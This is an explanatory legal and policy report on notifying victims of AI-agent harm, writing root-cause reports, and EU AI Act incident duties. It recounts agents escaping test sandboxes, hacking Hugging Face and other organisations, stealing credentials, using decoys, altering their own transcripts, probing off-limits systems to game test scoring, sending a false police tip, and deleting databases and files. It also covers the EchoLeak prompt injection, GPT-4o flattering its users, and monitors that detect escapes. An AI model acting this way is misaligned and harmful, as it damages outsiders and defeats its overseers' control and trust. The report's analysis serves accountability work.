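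The State Department heard on 8 October about visa applications submitted by an Anthropic model. A department official told Curi and colleagues that the model had submitted 19 in August and one in May through the department's public form. The department had processed none of them. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. Its public report left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are defensible reasons for an incomplete public report, provided the organisations themselves get the full details.

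None of the duties in the table clearly required Anthropic to tell the police. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has since announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the public and the organisations involved. But the statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, cites no legislation and names no penalty. It puts pressure on those labs, but a harmed person would struggle to enforce it in court.

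### The case for a general duty of notice

The argument for requiring a provider to notify anyone an agent harms is that the harmed person can limit the loss if told and often cannot find the cause themselves, while the provider can tell them with little effort. "Provider" here means whichever company learns of the harm, whether the model developer, the tool maker or the host.

Notice is most useful while the harm is still growing. In one of the July incidents, Claude stole a security company's login details and used them to get further into its systems. A company warned promptly can cancel the stolen details. Files deleted from a home computer can sometimes be recovered until new data overwrites them, so a hobbyist who knows at once can stop using the machine. A stranger harmed by an agent needs to hear within 30 days, because many agent logs last only that long. The police heard about the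 false tip after 81 days, though earlier notice would have saved very little because the tip was already in the spam records. These cases support a quick deadline for intrusions and serious losses better than a duty to report every stray form.

People often do not know that an agent was responsible. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the break-in. This is weak evidence of how often victims miss intrusions, because the company was searching for incidents that nobody had yet reported to it. Victims may also miss the cause because the evidence is hard to get. Ezell and colleagues point out that much of it, such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history, is missing from public records. The stranger's own server logs will not necessarily show that an agent was involved either. Deletions are easier to notice. Crane already knew that his database had disappeared,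 but a notice that off-site backups existed would have saved him much of a weekend.

Once a provider knows what happened and to whom, telling the people affected takes little more than an email. Finding out can take far more work. So the ease of telling people is a reason to require providers to disclose harm they already know about, but it is not by itself a reason to require them to search for harm.

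Providers also have a reason to stay silent. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police something they would probably never have discovered and received a public rebuke for it. ABC News notes that the Hugging Face break-in has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. If notice remains voluntary, companies that give it will face criticism and lawsuits that less candid competitors avoid. This may be the best reason to make notice a legal duty.

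### False alarms, unknown victims and unmonitored sessions

A duty to notify people of every suspected harm would flood them with useless warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The deliberately broad first stage flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the four break-ins that the company already knew about, but no others as serious.

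False alarms also cost money. If investigating a possible intrusion costs $15,000, as it does for the stranger, and only one notice in ten is correct, recipients would spend $150,000 for each real intrusion they confirmed. The duty to notify should therefore apply once someone has checked the flag and found good reason to believe that harm occurred. The notice should give the time, the address the agent used and what it did, so that the recipient can check its own records instead of paying for a full investigation. The Philadelphia police found the tip after Anthropic told them about it.

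A company's own checks can miss problems. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Its first search for break-ins also missed a set of transcripts, and it didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. An agent may therefore have entered a company's systems even if the company has received no notice.

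Sometimes the provider knows there are victims but not who they are. In one July incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A record of such a download may contain little more than a network address. Anthropic notified the registry's team and gave them technical details for recognising the attack. In September, it said it had notified all affected parties. After a less visible attack, some victims could easily remain untraced.

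Article 34 of the GDPR offers a model for such cases. It lets the controller make a public announcement when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, as long as the announcement informs them equally well. For an agent's intrusion, the announcement would need details such as the package's name and the hours it was available, so that victims could tell that they were affected.

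The tool maker can't easily identify the firm's customers because only the firm has a list of them. The tool maker can tell the firm, as the GDPR requires processors to tell controllers, and the firm can then tell its customers. This fails if the firm describes the incident as an ordinary outage, so the duty to notify would have to cover the firm as well.

A duty of notice is hardest to apply to providers that do not monitor sessions. If the duty begins when a company learns of harm, a company can avoid it by not looking. Even a company with strong reasons to look can be slow to find harm, as OpenAI was in discovering the Hugging Face intrusion. But requiring providers to read every session would take away the privacy that zero-retention customers chose.

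A sensible rule would depend on who is running the agent. A developer testing its own model should have to monitor it, because the developer has no customer's privacy to protect and chose to expose outsiders to the risk. Such monitoring is already practical. Anthropic now has a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned in the same article that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. His concern is a good reason to limit the duty to tests in which an agent could reach outside systems.

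A provider should have to disclose harm in customers' sessions when it discovers the harm or receives a credible report of it, but it should not have to read every session. On the user's own machine, the harness could show the hobbyist a plain message that the agent had just deleted a folder containing thousands of photos, without sending anything to the tool maker. It could not reliably warn the stranger, because it may be unable to identify the server's owner or determine whether the user had permission to access the server.

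## Root-cause reports

Unlike a notice, a root-cause report explains why the harm happened, gives the evidence for that explanation and lists what the company changed afterwards. Harmed people need this report to decide whether they can safely keep using the agent and, sometimes, whom to hold responsible. Companies are reluctant to write these reports because they can be used to assign responsibility.

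People usually get less than that. In the 48,000-file deletion, Fadilpašić reports, the agent apologised by saying "I broke something", which was true but would not help anyone prevent the next deletion. A timeline is more useful. In the invented log of the firm's deletion, the agent read an access key at 14:03:31 and used it to delete the volume twenty seconds later. But the timeline does not show why such a powerful key was in an old settings file, or why the host deleted live data without asking anyone to confirm.

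An agent's confession, even a specific one, is not a root-cause report either. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked the agent what had happened. It replied that it had tried to remove a stray folder named "US" and that its delete command had targeted the root of the drive instead. Because the reply quotes the command, an engineer can test it on a machine that holds no important data. A root-cause report would give the result of that test and explain why the harness let the command run.

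### Blameless reviews

Root-cause reports come from software operations, the work of keeping large online services running. Engineers in that field call them postmortems. In 2012 John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described a "blameless" version that drew on accident investigation in other fields. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* helped spread the practice. It describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, its causes and the follow-up work.

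In a blameless review, reviewers assume that everyone involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why the mistake looked sensible at the time. Suppose an engineer deletes the live database because its name differs from the test copy's by one letter. Renaming the databases would prevent a repeat. If the engineer were fired instead, the confusing names would remain, and colleagues would learn to withhold details from the next review.

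The people around an agent, such as the developer who left a key on a disk, need protection from punishment, though the agent itself does not. Investigators can also work out why an agent's action looked sensible somewhat more easily than a person's, because a full log contains nearly all the input the model received. The log does not cover the model's training, and only the model developer can explain that part.

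The phrase "root cause" wrongly suggests that an incident has only one cause. Who writes the report also matters, because each company knows mainly its own part in the incident. Railway could explain why its API had deleted the PocketOS volume immediately, but not why the agent had searched for a key.

### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a crew's error back to supervision and company practice. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes and match each class to the records that could confirm it.

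| Class of cause | What it covers | Records that help | Possible example in the firm's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, the harness | Model and system documentation, change logs, harness logs | The system prompt did not tell the agent to ask before deleting |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The user's instructions, tool permissions, tool errors | An old key could delete any volume |
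| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning text, responses and actions | The agent took live data for a test copy |

The four kinds of cognitive error need different repairs. If the agent never read the line that marked volume 71 as live, it failed at observation. If it read the line but did not connect it with the command, it failed at understanding. If it recognised the risk and went ahead, it failed at decision-making. If it set out to delete volume 17 and typed 71, it failed at execution. Ezell and colleagues use these labels for visible behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks the way people do.

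In one framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate cause of the harm. A report should therefore start with the cognitive error, such as "The agent mistook live data for a test copy."

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include a redacted log and identify the exact model and system version, the settings that affect how the model picks its words, and each tool, including what it let the agent do and what access it required. The developer would keep the full log for investigators, along with documentation of the training, a change log for every new version, and a record of how the agent got access to each tool. After a severe incident, investigators might get supervised access to the same model in the same software environment to re-create what happened.

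The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot meant that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data, until researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories gave Ezell and colleagues enough information to tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

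Ezell and colleagues' plan helps a small customer less than it might, because the fuller records go to "incident investigators" and a small customer does not have one. Unless a regulator or court appoints an investigator, the developer can largely decide who counts as one. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

### The Hugging Face break-in

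The fullest reports on an agent incident concern the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of tests called ExploitGym, without safeguards that its customers' products have. Agents that were supposed to work alone in sealed environments got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, published first, releasing *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company had worked out how the intruder got in, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI had the records that could identify the model, but did not yet know of its own involvement.

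According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had stored, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which connected the two investigations. By then the intrusion had been over for a week.

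OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. The tests resumed two days later, after repairs. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. This account is one of the most valuable parts of the report because an outsider could not have reconstructed it.

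The causes OpenAI names include impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their assignments. As evidence for the first, it reports that 198 of the 898 tests had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tests agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved test was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing off-limits systems.

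OpenAI has since restricted network access and extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but detecting a known incident in hindsight is easier than detecting a new one.

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate: Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time with a much larger set of transcripts, after they had pointed out that the first set was incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*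 (2026) puts their report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37.

Judging from the agents' written reasoning, the investigators thought the agents had broken in mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI scored the tests. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had described the break-in as an attempt to obtain test solutions. The agents could already work out the expected answers, but they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI was running no such check. The motive affects the remedy, because moving the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

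OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how effective the safeguards were, and how OpenAI handled the incident. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

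Greenblatt and the METR researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. Some activity was missing, and agents had altered some of the transcripts. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

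A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. This is a fair criticism of the investigation's terms. The 91-page report is strong evidence of what the agents did in July, but it can hardly settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. Even this limited investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, more than six times the firm's entire loss.

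### A cause in ordinary code

Most deletions need a much smaller investigation. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* puts the Claude Code deletion at 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The story rests on a developer's since-deleted Reddit post, so the details are hard to check, but the explanation still shows how short a root-cause report can be.

Claude Code was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. As part of this work, it had to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, links that make a Windows folder appear in a second place. The agent treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It also destroyed the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions of its files.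 Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup.

Programmers were writing clean-up scripts that followed links into the wrong folder long before language models existed. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that in this case the agent wrote the faulty script itself. The bug was ordinary, but a user could fairly complain that the agent wrote it and ran the script on live files.

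An investigator can run the script without the model on a copy of the same folders. It should make the same mistake every time, so its part in the loss is easy to prove. The remedies are clear even without knowing why the model wrote the faulty line. The script should check whether a folder is a link before deleting what is inside, and the user should keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

### What a developer can establish about its model

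A cause of the database deletion has to be something that, had it been different, would have made the deletion less likely, such as the key in the settings file or an instruction missing from the system prompt. "The model chose to delete the database" only restates the event. It doesn't explain why the model deleted the data in this session when the same model left it alone in many others, and it identifies nothing to change.

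The model may act differently if the session is run again. Models usually pick each word partly at random from several likely candidates. Even with that randomness turned off, small rounding differences on a busy server can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and one different word early on can lead to different actions later. The company may also have updated the model or the harness since the incident. The database that the agent deleted is gone, so the new session would start from different conditions.

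A developer can learn more by restoring a copy of the environment and repeating the session many times. If the agent deletes the volume in 12 of 100 reruns, but in only 1 of 100 when the system prompt tells it to ask first, the missing instruction probably contributed. If the agent never deletes the volume in 100 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which would mean many deletions in a product with millions of sessions.

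After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI similarly built a test of how often a model attacks off-limits systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with Codex's harness and system prompt could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level. These experiments cannot explain what happens inside the model when it oversteps.

The company can report other facts without running an experiment. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case in which Anthropic's software automatically switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. The switch may have contributed. A user could easily overlook such a change, but the company can look it up.

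A developer also knows what it changed recently, but that may not be enough to identify the cause. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, but would say only that they "may have played a part". An honest root-cause report can name a cause as only probable, as long as it gives the evidence.

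### Reports as evidence in court

A company that explains its mistake in writing gives claimants a document to quote if they sue.

American law removes part of the risk. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot use safety measures taken after the harm to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission. Suppose that a week after the firm loses its database, its host adds a 48-hour delay to deletions. The firm cannot use the new delay to prove that the host was careless. It may be able to cite the delay for another purpose, such as rebutting the host's argument that a delay was technically impossible.

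Rule 407 protects repairs, but several federal appeals courts have held that investigating an accident is not itself a repair. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled this way in a 1989 case about an air crash in Bali. A jury might therefore hear a report's account of the cause but not its list of changes. The rule also limits only what a claimant can use at trial, so it does not stop the claimant from obtaining the report beforehand. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's does not apply to strict liability claims, in which the claimant need not prove carelessness.

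Some companies have their lawyers commission the investigation, hoping to keep it confidential. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. This arrangement can protect legal advice and drafts, but not the underlying facts, and it sometimes fails altogether. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that it would not have commissioned a similar report without the prospect of a lawsuit.

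Legislators could give root-cause reports stronger protection. In the United States, claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. The Board is independent and can make companies provide evidence. A company that investigates itself decides what to include, so it has a weaker case for the same protection. A reasonable compromise would keep the company's conclusions out of court but leave the logs, version numbers and times available to both sides. Small claimants would lose some admissions, but they might get explanations that companies now withhold.

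### A minimum report for a small customer

A customer like the firm can reasonably ask the tool maker for a root-cause report of about a page, with the host filling in the parts only the host knows, but it cannot expect three investigators.

| Item | What the firm's report might contain |
|---|---|
| Action | The agent deleted volume 71 at 14:03:51 |
| Approval | A developer had asked for a login repair; the classifier allowed the deletion |
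| Versions | The model and harness in use, and any switch during the session |
| Access | The key came from an old settings file and could delete any volume |
| Recovery | Whether the host has a copy, and how old it is |
| Probable cause | The agent took live data for a test copy, and the host required no confirmation |
| Still unknown | Why the agent did not check what the volume held |
| Changes | What each company has changed, and when |

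The customer has to help the tool maker find the cause. If the tool maker has no copy of the session, the customer must send the relevant part of its own log. The user whose D: drive disappeared gave Cursor the software version, the model and a request ID, the sort of details a support engineer needs to find the right record.

A harness could fill in the action, approval, versions and some of the access details automatically, so even the hobbyist could reasonably expect those. Finding the probable cause takes an engineer's time, which would be easier to justify for the firm's loss than for the hobbyist's. But if many hobbyists lose folders in the same way, one published report could explain the cause to all of them.

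For now, a small customer can generally ask for a root-cause report but cannot insist on one. The company should answer questions about recovery within hours, but it can take a week or two to explain the cause. It can also send what it knows and correct it later. For example, OpenAI called the main model in the break-in "pre-release" in its first statement, then explained in a dated update a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release.

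## What the EU AI Act requires after an incident

A small customer can rarely insist on an explanation, but the EU AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, report serious incidents and investigate their causes. The companies owe these duties mainly to regulators, so a harmed person usually cannot enforce them. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary coding agents.

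### Who has duties and who can invoke them

The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. According to the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude Code, a firm whose programmers use it is a deployer, and a hobbyist who uses it for personal projects is neither.

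The AI Act does not give harmed people a general right to compensation. Its Recital 170 states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. Article 82 of the GDPR does give a right to compensation to people harmed by a breach of that law.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Who can invoke it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Provider of a high-risk system | Regulators | December 2027 or August 2028 |
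| 19, 26 | Keep logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, for logs they control | Regulators | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 73 | Report and investigate serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | Regulators | August 2026, but with little effect yet |
| 85 | Take complaints into account | Market surveillance authorities | Any person or company | August 2026 |
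| 86 | Explain certain decisions | Deployer of a high-risk system | The person affected | August 2026, but with little effect yet |
| 55 | Track and report serious incidents | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

All four claimants could use Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the article does not oblige it to open an investigation. The complaint has to identify a duty under the Act that the company failed to meet, because deleting a database is not in itself a breach.

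The responsible regulator depends on who developed the agent's underlying model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), amended the AI Act to give the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the model, which includes Claude Code and Codex. A national authority normally remains responsible for an agent built on another company's model, like the one at PocketOS.

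A complaint to the AI Office could help preserve evidence. The Office can order a company to explain its system and to keep the documents needed to check compliance. But the complainant has no right to a copy, and the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. Any fine goes into the EU's general budget.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that refuses a loan because of an AI credit score would have to explain the score's role and the main elements of its decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The right does not apply when a firm's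 agent deletes a customer's bookings, because the firm has not made a decision about that customer in this sense.

### When a coding agent is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its intended use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Annex III does not list writing software or administering servers, so a coding agent sold for general programming is not high-risk, no matter how much damage its mistakes can do.

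A company can turn a coding agent into a high-risk system by setting it up to rank job applicants, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under Article 25, the company then becomes the system's provider and takes on the duties of logging and reporting. The original provider must help it comply, but can avoid this duty by clearly stating in its terms that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

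Critical infrastructure is a less certain route to high-risk status. Annex III covers safety components used to run electricity, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The Omnibus defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers the health and safety of "persons or property", so an agent guarding a large cloud host's storage systems might qualify. But the Omnibus also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent asked to repair a login on a test site fits that exclusion.

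An agent does not become high-risk just because it writes code for a high-risk product. The provider of the finished product must ensure that the product meets the Act's requirements.

The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technical codes for the kinds of system an outside testing body is qualified to assess. These codes do not make agents high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification at about the same time as the Omnibus. The Commission appears to have issued no separate guidance on agents.

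### Logs and incident reports for high-risk systems

If the firm's agent were high-risk, the Act would require better record-keeping. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Claude Code keeps records for 30 days by default, so a firm that discovered a problem in the second month would already have lost its evidence.

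*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary technical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. Claude Code's ambiguous "config" label is an example. The paper proposes a stricter reading of Article 12 than regulators have adopted so far.

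Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The latest it can report is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. This limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

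The provider then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would be useful after a deletion, when investigators may want to re-run the session. Article 73 comes closer than any other provision in the Act to requiring a root-cause report, but it gives the harmed person no right to see the findings.

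Article 26 separately requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

### Is a deleted database "serious harm to property"?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also questions whether authorities can apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly.

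The argument for counting a database as property is based on the purpose of reporting, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. An agent's repeated destruction of companies' records is such a pattern, and a business may value its database more than the server that holds it. The definition also includes indirect harm, which would cover the missed bookings.

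However, EU law does not consistently treat data as property. The new Product Liability Directive lists destruction of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that its drafters did not think "property" covered data. Even if data qualifies, the harm has to be serious, and a $60,000 loss that threatens a small firm may look minor to an authority responsible for a whole country. The definition does not require harm to property to be irreversible, so a later recovery would not automatically rule out a report, though it would make the harm less serious.

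A single deletion on the scale of the firm's would therefore probably not count as serious harm to property. If the same fault destroyed hundreds of companies' databases, the harm would be much more likely to count. If the database contained personal data, a claimant could instead argue that the incident breached the GDPR's security rules, which exist to protect a fundamental right. This argument may be stronger, because the definition sets no separate threshold of seriousness for such a breach.

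The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 for comment on 26 September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it seems not to have appeared by early December.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed those rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

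Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so probably no provider has to report under it before December 2027. The same doubt applies to Article 86, which also depends on the postponed rules.

The rules will generally not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. Coding agents are updated often, so whether the rules apply to them may depend on which updates count as significant. Replacing an agent's underlying model could well count, while correcting an error message would not.

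### Incident duties for the most capable models

Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The reporting duty applies whether or not the agent is a high-risk system, so it can cover a coding agent that runs on such a model.

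The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. They must submit a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. They must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including which of the model's outputs contributed and which safeguards failed.

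Whether data is property therefore already matters to model developers. If the firm's loss counted as serious harm to property, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Many developers will not learn of their model's involvement unless the customer or the tool maker tells them.

The Commission has also published a reporting template, and according to act legal, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report, but a court in a damages case might still draw its own conclusions from the facts in the report.

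A harmed person has no right to the incident report and no clear way to enforce Article 55. The Act does let "downstream providers", companies that build systems on another company's model, complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Anysphere could have complained after the PocketOS deletion, but PocketOS could not because it was only a customer.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

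The summer break-ins are the first serious test of these rules. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentions AI agents as one use of these models and loss of control as one of the risks.

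Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says Meta reportedly received questions too. The requests were therefore probably a wider check on leading developers as well as a response to the break-ins.

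Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisation based in the EU. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

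The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the companies' tests. Their argument is strongest for the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in and much weaker for a model already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had been on the market for about nine months when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test.

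The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception may not help the Commission much. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and both companies say they meant to keep their agents inside a test environment.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. If development were wholly exempt, that reference to it would mean very little. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's reading is therefore persuasive for models that a company sells or is preparing to sell, but a court could still decide that a prototype never meant for the market falls outside the Act.

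Virkkunen has said the Act is adequate for the risks from autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament disagree. Uuk reports that they worry people and businesses are not fully protected when large companies run experiments that can harm outsiders.

### The four claimants under the Act

The hobbyist can complain to a regulator but would struggle to name a duty that the tool maker breached. A collective action is more promising if many people lose files in the same way. Article 110, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the AI Act to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court on behalf of consumers. These organisations can seek compensation where EU or national law already allows it, but they would still have to show a breach of the AI Act.

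The Act gives the firm more duties than rights. As a deployer, it must take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who use the agent, meaning their understanding of how to use AI and of its risks. The Omnibus softened this duty, and the firm does not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Its customer might still ask whether anyone had told the developers not to leave powerful access keys in old settings files, but the Act gives the customer no right to demand an answer or the $8,000.

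The stranger's loss is the most likely of the four to be reported to the AI Office. If the agent ran on one of the most capable models and the intrusion was serious enough, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. But neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the developer to tell the stranger, who could still spend $15,000 to get information the AI Office already had.

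### Using a breach to support a claim

A claimant can use a breach of the Act as evidence in a claim under another law, and a national court may treat the breach as a sign of carelessness. German law also allows claims for breach of a law meant to protect individuals, though it is unsettled which parts of the Act qualify. Under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of mandatory safety requirements can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made breaches of the Act useful in negligence claims too, but the Commission withdrew it.

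The breach must also be connected to the loss. If a provider never built the required logging into a high-risk system, the claimant can argue that the missing evidence should not count against them. But if the provider's only breach was reporting a deletion a week late, the delay does not help the court determine why the agent deleted the data. A late report might still support a later victim's claim. If a provider hid a fault in March and the same fault destroyed another company's records in May, that company could argue that a prompt report would have led to a repair in time.

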